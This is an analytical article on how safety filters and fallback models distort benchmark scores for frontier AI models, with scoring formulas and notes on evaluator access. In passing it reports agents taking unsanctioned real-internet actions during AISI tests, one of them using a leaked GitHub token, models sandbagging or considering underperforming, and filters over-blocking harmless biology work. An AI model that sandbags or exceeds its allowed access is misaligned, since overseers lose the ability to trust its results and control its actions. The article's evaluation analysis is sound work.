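In Anthropic's September results on ProgramBench, where teams of Fable 5.1 agents worked with the classifiers switched on, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the attempts but fewer than 1% of all turns. Either figure alone could mislead readers, the first into thinking that the test mostly measured the fallback model and the second into assuming that the filter hardly mattered. The effect of the filter also depends on which turns it blocks, because one blocked turn can change the outcome of a task and another can be trivial.

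#### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

The rate of mistaken blocks also depends on which total a provider divides by. Suppose that in one day a filter blocks 950 dual-use biology requests and 50 harmless ones, and lets 9,950 other harmless biology requests through. Then 5% of its blocks were mistakes, but it blocked only 0.5% of the harmless requests. Neither figure counts the dual-use blocks as mistakes, so neither reflects the experience of a virologist whose requests were all among those 950.

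Anthropic charges for certain biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It says on its help page that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, the month LatchBio published its results. That claim and LatchBio's results are compatible if most of the blocked tasks fell under subjects that Anthropic means to block, and if most ordinary biology questions now get through. Outsiders can't check this without the underlying counts.

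### OpenAI and Google

Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google are scarce, and the closest ones measure something else. OpenAI's Daybreak comparison covered attack techniques that the company restricts on purpose, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused most of the requests, so the result is little help in estimating how often filters mistakenly block ordinary work.

Promptfoo's *Agentic Binary Reverse-Engineering Capability Gaps* summarises a study closer in subject to ProgramBench, in which AI agents analysed compiled programs. It reports results for 254 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 256 with Opus 5, excluding refusals and attempts that exceeded the model's context window. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing the models' answers, but they make it impossible to calculate how often either company's filters blocked a request.

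For Gemini, the measured block rate would depend first on the filter settings. With the defaults, the fixed protections would account for most blocks in a test. A tester who turned on the adjustable filters could get a higher rate from the same model.

Comparing the three companies directly would not be hard. Someone could send the 120 textbook questions to all of them on the same day, report the settings, and count the blocks using each company's own signals. More questions per subject would make the estimates more precise. If a subject had 100 questions and none were blocked, the upper limit on the true block rate would be about 4%, down from 22%. Until someone runs this comparison, Fable's high block rates on biology can't show that Anthropic's filters make more mistakes than its competitors' do.

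### Whether the mistakes are worth it

Anthropic accepts false positives mainly because a mistaken block only sends a biologist to a weaker model, while a missed harmful request could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help of a kind unavailable elsewhere.

It also argues that harmless and harmful biology often look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request for help with either could come from a pharmaceutical company or from someone pretending to work for one, and the text alone may not reveal which. Better training can't remove that overlap, although checking who is asking might help.

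Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, including for the large majority of users who never ask about biology. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave a similar defense of the decision not to wait. Mowshowitz was annoyed by some blocks, including those on questions about Fable's own system card, but argued that the realistic alternative to a model that falls back to Opus 5% of the time was having Opus all the time.

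*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported the day after the launch that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. The write-up of the textbook test described Fable 5 as largely unusable for tutoring, discussing scientific literature and automated testing in the affected subjects, and warned that one blocked subagent could halt a whole multi-agent job. LatchBio's complaint in September was narrower but harder to dismiss, because it came after the biology update and included tasks with no obvious connection to weapons.

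Mowshowitz's argument is strong for a typical user but weak for a biologist, because the 5% is an average. Someone who works on viruses may get Opus for nearly every request, and an API customer who hasn't switched fallback on gets no answer when a request is blocked. The August update reduced the number of people affected, but those who still are ask the questions that most resemble a biology benchmark.

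## How blocked items change a benchmark score

When a safety filter blocks some of a benchmark's items, the rule for counting those items can change the score more than the model's own work does. For the same runs of one test, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 22.90% if answers from fallback models count and 10.69% if they don't.

### Three scores and two bounds

Call an item *touched* if a filter intervened at any point in it, whether the tester then got an empty reply or another model's answer. Take a test with N items, of which T are touched. The tested model gets A of the untouched items right. Another B items are touched but still end in a right answer, because a fallback model helped. The three scores are:

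- strict score = A ÷ N
- blended score = (A + B) ÷ N
- untouched-item score = A ÷ (N − T)

If the tester runs every item several times, all four letters count runs instead of items.

The strict score estimates how often the tested model answers correctly without being blocked by the filter or helped by a fallback. An API customer who leaves fallback off should see a similar success rate. The blended score estimates how often the deployed system succeeds with a particular fallback arrangement, as in the index that Artificial Analysis published for Fable 5. The untouched-item score estimates how well the model does on the items that the filter does not block, which may be much easier or harder than the whole test.

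None of these is model capability on the full test. For that, a tester would need to know what share of the touched items the model would have got right with the filter off. Call that unknown share q:

model capability = (A + q × T) ÷ N

Since q lies somewhere between 0 and 1, capability lies between two bounds:

- lower bound = A ÷ N, which counts every touched item as a failure
- upper bound = (A + T) ÷ N, which counts every touched item as a success

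The lower bound is the strict score. The gap between the bounds is T ÷ N, the touched share, so a tester can calculate how informative a run can be before grading any answers.

Anyone who reads one of the three scores as a measure of the model is guessing at q. The strict score assumes q is zero. The blended score assumes the tested model would have done as well on the touched items as the fallback arrangement did, and the untouched-item score assumes it would have done as well on the touched items as on the rest.

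The bounds hold only if the filter doesn't alter the untouched items. Fable 5's silent safeguard, which weakened some answers without leaving a trace, would have violated this assumption. An answer from a fallback model that the tester's log search missed would also violate it, as would a safety check that used up time on a timed task. The model's own refusals count as failures on untouched items, so the bounds describe what the model does without outside intervention, including its trained tendency to refuse.

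### Two of Vals AI's results

Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It published the two percentages and the number of fallback-assisted runs for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SRE Bench (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). The other figures follow from those. For example, 79.03% of 267 runs is 211 runs.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
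| Runs (N) | 267 | 262 |
| Touched runs (T) | 23 | 195 |
| Untouched and right (A) | 211 | 28 |
| Touched and right (B) | 16 | 32 |
| Strict score | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Blended score | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Untouched-item score | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |
| Bounds for the unfiltered model | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

The Terminal-Bench result is usable because Fable 5.1 solves roughly four in five tasks or more, no matter how it would have done on the 23 runs the safety filter affected. The bounds are still too wide to rank it against another model that scores 83%.

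The SRE Bench results provide little information about the model's own ability, because a model that can barely do the work or one that does it very well could have produced them. The 41.8% is based on only a quarter of the runs, and the filter determined which ones, so it is not a reliable middle estimate. The 22.9% is a good measure of the product, since a company that bought Fable 5.1 with those fallbacks for this kind of work should expect about that score.

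Vals AI lists the 22.9% with an error margin of 2.60 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance variation among the runs but not for the uncertainty about what the model would have done alone in 195 of them, which is many times larger on this test.

The most extreme example is RareBench, a test of diagnosis used in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). The filter blocked 1,115 of its 1,122 items before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's first suggestion was right in four cases, or 0.36% of the total (confidence interval 0.1% to 0.9%). The narrow interval makes the score look precise, but only seven items got past the filter. The paper rejects the score as a measure of diagnostic ability, and reports that Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 scored between 20.9% and 27.7% on the same task.

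Leaving out the blocked items would not have produced a usable result, because only six answers could be scored. The untouched-item score is four out of six, or 67%, more than double the best score among the other three models. The bounds run from 0.4% to 99.7%. There is no blended score because no fallback model answered any of the 1,945 items that Fable 5 refused across the study's benchmarks.

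### How a rank can collapse while the index stands still

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, contains a lot of material that triggered Fable 5's original filters. In June, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a blended score of 93.18% on it, which ranked second. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56% and dropped the model to 94th. But the Vals Index, which combines several tests, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

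GPQA had at most about 0.6% of the weight in the index, and possibly none. Its score fell by 37.6 points, while the index fell by only 0.22. Gains on other tests could not have offset GPQA's fall, because a strict score can never be higher than the blended one. If GPQA had made up a tenth of the index, its fall would have lowered the index by almost 3.8 points. The index was therefore a poor place to look for signs of the filtering that affected GPQA.

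The two GPQA scores also show roughly how often the filter intervened. Fallback-assisted answers supplied 37.6 points of the blended score, so the filter intervened on at least 37.6% of the questions. It intervened on at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.6% correctly without help. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it was allowed to finish.

#### What the blended score conceals

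Around two in five of those questions went to a different model, Opus 4.8, but this isn't apparent from the 93.18% score because Opus 4.8 is also very good at GPQA. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports its score as 92.42%. If the filter had blocked every question, Opus 4.8 would have answered the whole test, and the score reported for "Fable 5" would have been about 92.4%, less than a point lower. On Vals AI's later list of 138 models, Fable 5 ranks tenth and Opus 4.8 sixteenth, so blocking every question would have lowered Fable 5's rank by about six places.

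Blocking is hardest to detect from a blended score when the fallback model is nearly as good as the tested one. It is easier to detect when the fallback is weak, but a low score could also mean that the test is hard. On SRE Bench, only 32 of the 195 fallback-assisted runs succeeded.

An agent may not notice when a request is rerouted to another model. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down computer environments, set Opus 4.8 as the fallback on every request to Fable 5. Of the 801 trials, 27.6% contained at least one answer from Opus, and nothing unusual happened from the agent's side. The study treats rerouting and refusal as separate outcomes, whereas strict scoring gives zero both to a run that ended at a block and to one that Opus completed correctly.

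### Why untouched items are a biased sample

Dropping the items affected by the filter can bias the benchmark score, because the filter selects items by their content rather than at random. An item's content is also related to how hard it is and how well a particular model handles it.

Agents' Last Exam is a good place to see this, though its published figures need some checking first. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which its safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, for a composite of 22.0%. The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. These figures don't fit together. If d is the diverted share, then:

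22.8 × (1 − d) + 17.6 × d = 22.0

That gives a d of about 15%. With 35% of the tasks diverted, the composite would have been 21.0%.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's own report, suggests an explanation. It also gives Fable 5 an overall pass rate of 22.0% on a public set of 152 tasks, and says that some tasks were run three times. No whole number of passes out of 152 gives 22.0%, so the figure is probably an average over repeated runs. The split figures do fit whole numbers. If Fable 5 passed 23 of 101 untouched tasks and 9 of 51 diverted ones, the rates are 22.8% and 17.6%, and 34% of the 152 tasks were diverted. The composite for a single run with these results would be 21.1%.

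The 35% is probably about right, and the 22.0% probably comes from a different set of runs. The 15% estimate is imprecise because one extra pass in 152 tasks moves the composite by about 0.7 points, which moves the implied diverted share by about 13 points.

The 5.2-point gap between untouched and diverted tasks may partly reflect differences between the tasks as well as the filter's effect, because the safeguards tended to divert scientific tasks. Other models' results can help show whether the diverted tasks were also harder. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%, apparently on the same untouched tasks, and their overall rates in the benchmark's report are 24.0% and 15.8%. The untouched tasks were therefore about as hard as the rest for those two models.

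This is some reassurance about difficulty in general, but it doesn't make 22.8% a fair estimate for Fable 5 on the whole exam. That would require Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 to be the same in science as in law or accounting. Anthropic put filters on biology because it thought the model was unusually strong there, so the lead may well be larger on the diverted tasks. The reconstructed counts give bounds of 15.1%, slightly below Opus 4.8's own score, and 48.7%, about twice GPT-5.5's.

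#### Harder items, longer items and better answers

Difficulty can matter a great deal on other tests. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could predict the response of a program, a game or some other environment to an action. On average, the models were right 43.49% of the time when the action changed nothing in the environment, and 5.10% of the time when it changed things beyond those it named. An average model could therefore score about 43% on untouched items if a filter let through only the first kind, and about 5% if it let through only the second.

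Four Claude models refused large parts of *GlobeBench*, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and Saban and colleagues scored those items as failures. The last two columns below follow from their counts:

| Model | Refused, of 1,632 | Strict score | Untouched-item score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 7.3% | 36.8% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 | 15.9% | 44.2% | 79.9% |
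| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 21.6% | 36.6% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 26.3% | 44.9% | 67.7% |

Fable 5.1's strict score is three times Fable 5's, mostly because refusals dropped. Their untouched-item scores are level, but that comparison can also mislead, because Fable 5's score covers 323 items and Fable 5.1's covers 964. If the items that only Fable 5.1 answered were harder, level scores would mean that it had improved.

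Task length can also bias the sample. In *Permission Denied*, Opus answered 29.9% of all requests but appeared in only 27.6% of trials, so those trials must have been at least 12% longer on average than the others. Longer tasks are more likely to trigger a block, and they are often harder. Opus may also have needed more steps than Fable 5 would have, so the blocks themselves could have made some trials longer.

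As in grading, the filter may block good answers more often than bad ones, which would make the untouched-item score too low. Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks that involve writing attack code and solves 20. The filter easily detects working attacks, so it blocks 18 of the 20 correct answers but only 4 of the 20 failed attempts. Of the 18 untouched items, 2 are right, so the untouched-item score is 11%, even though the model solved half the tasks.

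The items that get past a filter aren't always the easy ones. *EnigmaForge* (2026) got only 14 answers from Fable 5.1 in 600 attempts, because the filter blocked 585 and one failed for technical reasons. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on those 14, and several were answers to some of the hardest problems in the set. These results show that Fable 5.1 can solve some very hard problems of this type, but not how often it would. A strict score, which counts blocked attempts as failures, would have been near zero.

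### Four attempts at a correction

#### Weighting by subject

If a filter blocks most of the questions in one subject, a tester can score each subject separately and combine the scores using the subjects' original weights. For example, a test might have 50 biology questions and 50 physics questions, with 40 of the biology questions blocked. The model answers 5 of the remaining 10 correctly, along with 45 of the 50 in physics. Its score on the 60 unblocked questions is 83%, which overstates its performance because 50 of them are in physics, its stronger subject. Weighting the two subjects equally gives 70%.

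The correction assumes that the 10 biology questions resemble the 40 blocked ones. If the 10 are about plant classification and the 40 are about viruses, "biology" is too broad a category, but narrower categories would each contain fewer questions. Even with the broad category, a single biology answer moves the corrected score by five points. The correction is impossible when a filter blocks a subject completely, as Fable 5's did with all 15 high-school biology questions in June's textbook test. It also doesn't work for the attack-code example, where every task belongs to the same subject and the bias comes from the quality of the answers.

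#### Matching on difficulty

A tester can use other models' results to judge how hard each item is, then estimate the tested model's success on blocked items from its success on unblocked items of similar difficulty. This should work reasonably well if the model's strengths and weaknesses resemble those of the other models, but badly if it is more capable than they are.

*GlobeBench* has a clear case of the second kind. On 952 of its hardest items, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 33.5% of the time, while the median for the other 19 models was 2.2%. If a filter had blocked Astra on all 952, a tester who relied on the other models would have predicted a success rate close to zero. No model succeeded on 631 of the benchmark's tasks, so testers can't tell from the results which of those tasks models are close to solving. This method is weakest for the strongest models and the hardest items, which evaluators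 care about most.

#### Running the blocked items again

Retrying a blocked item is useful when the block was partly due to chance. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so Vals AI's 267 runs amount to three per task, and a task that was blocked once may still have two unblocked runs. When the item is a single question and the filter reacts to its wording, a second attempt will usually be blocked too.

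An agent can take different steps each time it attempts the same task. An agent repairing a website might open a log file full of attack traces on its first attempt and be blocked. On its second, it might skip the file, avoid triggering the filter and miss the cause of the fault. If the tester keeps only the unblocked run, the score reflects only the less thorough attempt.

Rewording a blocked item may get an answer, but it may also change what the item tests. Opus 5 refused all 120 of the formally presented problems in *EnigmaForge* but accepted some of those written as prose. Solving a prose version also requires translating the story into a formal problem, which is a skill in itself.

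Rerunning blocked items after a filter has been updated means testing a different system. After Fable 5 returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compared it with the original release on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The score for building integrations fell from 61.33% to 59.33%, and the score for debugging from a running system's data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. A tester who filled the gaps in a June run with July answers would have combined two deployed systems into one score. The benchmark may also have changed. Snorkel AI lists a version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam with 122 tasks, so results from a new run on that version couldn't fill the gaps in the June results.

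#### Dropping the items for every model

A tester comparing models can remove every item affected by a filter from all the models' results, so that each model is scored on the same questions. This is fairer than comparing Fable 5's score on 101 tasks of Agents' Last Exam with GPT-5.5's score on 152. On the tasks they had in common, the two models were only one percentage point apart.

The shared set can become very small, however. Removing the items Fable 5 refused from *GlobeBench* would leave 323 of the 1,632 items for all 20 models, and removing those refused by the other three Claude models could leave fewer. The strictest filter in the group would in effect determine which items count for every model. A company whose model was poor at chemistry could improve its rank by blocking chemistry questions, since they would no longer count toward its rivals' scores either.

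Some comparisons don't need any correction. Opus 4.8 refused no *GlobeBench* items and scored 20.0%. Opus 5.5 scored 26.3% even with all 675 of its refusals counted as failures, so it is better at this test than Opus 4.8 however it would have done on the blocked items. But Opus 5's score could be anywhere from 15.9% to 79.9%, and no reweighting of its 588 answers can show whether it beats Opus 4.8.

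## Testing the same model with its safeguards switched off

When a filter blocks some test items, a tester can only put bounds on how the model would have done on them. A tester who can switch the filter off can give the same model the same test twice, once with the filter and once without. The unfiltered run shows how the model does on the blocked items, and the tester takes the difference between the two scores as the filter's effect.

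The second run needs a *safeguards-off configuration*, which serves the same weights without some or all of the external filters. The filter relevant to the test must be among those removed. A version of Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filter would work for a hacking benchmark, but a virology benchmark needs a version without the biology filter.

### What has to stay fixed

Comparing task by task gives the clearest result. For each task, the tester subtracts the success rate with the filter from the success rate without it, then averages these differences over the whole test. If a model solves a task on four of five attempts without the filter and on one of five with it, the difference is 0.6. A task that the model never solves, with or without the filter, has a difference of zero, so the tester won't mistake a very hard task for a blocked one.

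The filter must be the only difference between the filtered and unfiltered runs. The model snapshot, item wording, harness and its tools, reasoning effort, time and output limits, number of attempts and grader all have to stay the same. The hardware does too, as Anthropic found when it tested how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. The processor had varied between runs. When Anthropic repeated the test with the same processor throughout, Claude Opus 4.7's speedup went from about 35-fold to 51-fold. A difference that large between a filtered run and an unfiltered one would obscure the effect of most filters.

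The tester also has to choose what happens after a block, because the result depends on it:

gap between the scores = share of trials blocked × (unfiltered model's success rate on those trials − success rate after a block)

The gap in scores between the runs with and without safeguards comes from the trials the filter blocked, because the same model completes all the others in both runs. With fallback off, nearly every blocked trial fails, so the gap measures how much successful work the filter prevented. With fallback on, the gap also depends on how well the fallback model does on the blocked trials.

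### Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.1 results come close to a paired test. Mythos 5 and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, each attempted the 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials each. Fable 5 ran in the same harness at the same reasoning effort. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The filter was triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials (93 trials, if it also made 445), and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks.

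Suppose the filter had picked those trials at random, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it does on the whole test. Fable 5 would then have scored:

0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%

Its actual score was 2.6 points lower, which amounts to about a dozen trials.

A difference of a dozen trials could be chance. If each trial is an independent pass or fail, the 2.6-point shortfall has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and chance alone would produce a deviation at least that large more than one time in five. The whole 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and chance would produce one that large about one time in nine. The noise from repeating the same 89 tasks is probably smaller than this, because a model passes some tasks every time and fails others every time. But different computing setups add noise too. Harbor, which maintains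 the test's official leaderboard, got 81% for GPT-5.5 with this harness, while Anthropic got 83% with the same harness and reasoning effort.

However, the filter didn't block trials at random, and the mix of tasks it blocked could explain the shortfall. By the formula above, a 3.7-point gap with 20.9% of trials blocked implies that Mythos 5 would have done 17.7 points better on those trials than Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did between them (3.7 ÷ 0.209). On the full test, Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points. The blocked tasks would have to include many that Mythos 5 can solve and Opus 4.8 can't, and not just harder tasks, because a task that both models fail adds nothing to the gap. That is plausible for a cybersecurity filter, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 substantially outperforms Opus 4.8 on every cybersecurity test in the system card.

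Changing models partway through a task may also lower the success rate. Opus 4.8 inherits files and a plan from another model, with part of the time limit already gone. It might also benefit, since a stronger model has done the first part of the work. A tester could compare Opus 4.8's success after taking over with its success on the same tasks from scratch. If it solved 70% either way, the handover would have made no difference. If it solved 83% from scratch and 70% after taking over, the handover would explain the drop. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 on every task and could make this comparison, but the system card reports only averages. The choice of tasks seems the most likely explanation, though with so few trials the averages can't rule out the others.

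The gap would have been much larger with fallback off. If Mythos 5 can solve 80% of the blocked tasks, and every block had ended the trial, Fable 5 would have trailed by about 17 points (0.209 × 80).

On SWE-bench, which tests ordinary software repair, the filter made little difference:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5's lead over Fable 5 | Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
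| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0 | 1.6 |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems with five attempts at each, so the 0.5-point gap has a standard error of about 0.6 points and could easily be noise. A strong fallback model can't explain the small gap, because Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by more on both SWE-bench tests than on Terminal-Bench. If the filter had diverted a fifth of the attempts at random, Fable 5 would have lost about 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.3 on SWE-bench Pro. The filter therefore probably diverted few attempts. The identical OSWorld scores are weaker evidence of this, since diverting a fifth of those attempts would have lowered the score by only about 0.3 points.

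### Removing the refusals as well

Switching off the filter leaves the model's own refusals in place, and these can matter more than the filter did, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's security requests. To measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, developers also use helpful-only models. These are made with further training, which changes the weights, so comparing one with the product doesn't isolate the filter's effect. A higher score may come from fewer refusals, but the extra training may also have improved or weakened the model's abilities.

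In its biology tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests about known biological weapons. It used the final model for automated tests about novel weapons, where refusals weren't a problem. Anthropic didn't directly compare the two, but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

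That expectation is reasonable and fairly easy to check. Anthropic could run both versions on harmless biology questions that neither refuses. A large difference in scores would mean the snapshot was a poor stand-in for the final model. Matching scores would be reassuring, though the test wouldn't cover the dangerous tasks. Even the helpful-only version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

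A model can also fall short of its ability without refusing anything. In Anthropic's repeat of the training-speed test, Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup, far below the older Opus 4.7's 51-fold. It typically made one more round of improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the low average had more to do with persistence than with ability. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

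Sometimes a test is too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR couldn't establish an upper limit from the results and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. A safeguards-off score is therefore safer to read as a minimum than as a maximum.

### Which outside evaluators get unfiltered models

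The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, partly to find out whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. CyberScoop quotes AISI's statement that switching off the developers' cyber classifiers was standard in its cyber testing. OpenAI (2026) confirms that AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers off "to measure underlying capability".

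During those tests in July 2026, some AI agents that AISI had told to break into three connected simulated networks also took unsanctioned actions on the real internet. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do with their internet access, and it considers this a possible cause.

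OpenAI responded by promising to review how it assesses requests for internet access and lowered safeguards, so outside evaluators may find both harder to get. Internet access also complicates any comparison of scores. If the unfiltered agent can download its own tools and the filtered agent can't, the gap between their scores would reflect both the tools and the missing filters.

OpenAI has given some private organisations the access needed for a paired test. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety ran the company's models both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI also provides helpful-only models when a test requires them. For example, a panel of experts used one to try out biological scenarios before the release of GPT-5. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves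 their publications. It offers them payment that doesn't depend on the results.

Anthropic lets outside evaluators test a version of a model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. Readers who know which version was tested can tell whether it was trained to refuse requests, but not which filters outside the model were on.

METR's position at Anthropic is also less clear than AISI's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work, so METR's team can probably use models of that class with fewer filters than the public gets. This is an inference, though, and even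 if it is correct, the team may not have permission to run a hacking or virology benchmark with every filter off.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw private reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to assess whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, which doesn't require a comparison with the filtered product.

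Even an evaluator with deep access may be unable to publish the numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Under similar terms, readers might learn that an evaluator had run a paired test but not see the two scores.

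OpenAI brought in METR and three other organisations in November 2026, mostly to study whether models behave as intended (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings. METR can sample versions of a model saved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These versions may well run without the filters that customers face, but METR's task is to look for misbehaviour, not to measure how much a filter lowers a score.

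The fourth organisation, Transluce, published detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and to their raw reasoning. The terms don't mention switching filters off. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and it says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. However, Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI turned down.

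### What other testers can do

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets people download the weights, so a tester with suitable computers can run it and control the whole system. The tester can compare scores with and without a filter while changing nothing else, and can also retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI went further with its own open-weight gpt-oss models, training them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead.

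The results apply only to the open model. If a filter lowers that model's score on a chemistry test by five points, the same filter might lower Fable 5's score by one point or twenty, depending on how many of the blocked questions Fable 5 could have answered correctly.

Vetted customers can approximate a comparison with and without safeguards by running a security benchmark on both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, provided the benchmark counts as permitted work. Filters may still block some of their requests on Mythos 5.1, so the difference in scores would show the effect of loosening the filter and would probably understate the effect of removing it.

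A *proxy question* is a harmless question that takes much the same skill to answer as a dangerous one. A tester might ask a model to work out why a large batch of baker's yeast failed to grow, instead of asking about a dangerous bacterium. If the filter lets the yeast question through, an ordinary customer can run the test.

Anthropic used harmless work in this way to study Mythos 5's ability to replace scarce experts. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three biologists were generalists and three specialized in plant disease. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, but Anthropic considered the result the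 strongest sign from any single test that the model was approaching the company's threshold for novel weapons.

That exercise used Mythos 5, and refusals didn't limit the model's performance. An outsider using Fable 5 might have found that the filter blocked the rice project too, since a proxy has to look harmless to both the filter and the model. The tasks that Fable 5.1 seldom refused in LatchBio's test, such as choosing a statistical test, might work as proxies. But choosing a statistical test is very different from designing a pathogen, and the less a proxy resembles the dangerous task, the less its score shows about that task.

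A tester can check whether harmless questions are a good proxy for dangerous ones by giving both to several unfiltered models, such as open-weight ones. If the models that do well on questions about yeast also do well on questions about dangerous bacteria, a high score for Fable 5 on yeast is some evidence that it could help with the bacteria. This relationship may not hold for a much more capable model, or for one whose developer removed dangerous material from its training data. Such a model could be excellent at growing yeast but lack the specific facts that the dangerous task requires.

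## Why dangerous-capability thresholds are judged on the unfiltered model

Major AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to add protections. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Under the framework, OpenAI must not release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

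A company testing whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold has to decide whether to leave the safety filters on.

### Why a filtered test can't settle the question

The case for switching the filters off has four steps:

1. A threshold decides whether a model needs a protection, such as a biology filter.
2. The company therefore needs to know what the model could do without that filter.
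3. A test with the filter on can produce a low score either because the model lacks the ability or because the filter blocked it.
4. If the model lacks the ability, the filter is unnecessary. If the filter blocked it, the filter is essential. A low score is compatible with both, so it can't justify going without the filter.

Doctors face the same problem when a patient taking blood pressure tablets has a normal reading. That reading alone is not a reason to stop the tablets, because they may have produced it.

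Suppose a company requires a biology filter on any model that can solve at least 50 of 100 weapons-related tasks. Its new model can solve 70, but the company runs the test through its public API, where the filter blocks every task, so the model scores zero. Under the company's rule, the model needs no filter, so the company removes it and releases a model that can solve 70 of the tasks for anyone who asks. If the company then repeats the test, the model scores 70 and the rule requires the filter again, which would return the next score to zero.

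A score of zero might prompt someone to check the logs, but the mistake is harder to notice when fallback is switched on. If an older model answers the blocked tasks and solves 30 of them, the company sees a score of 30, which looks normal for a moderately capable model.

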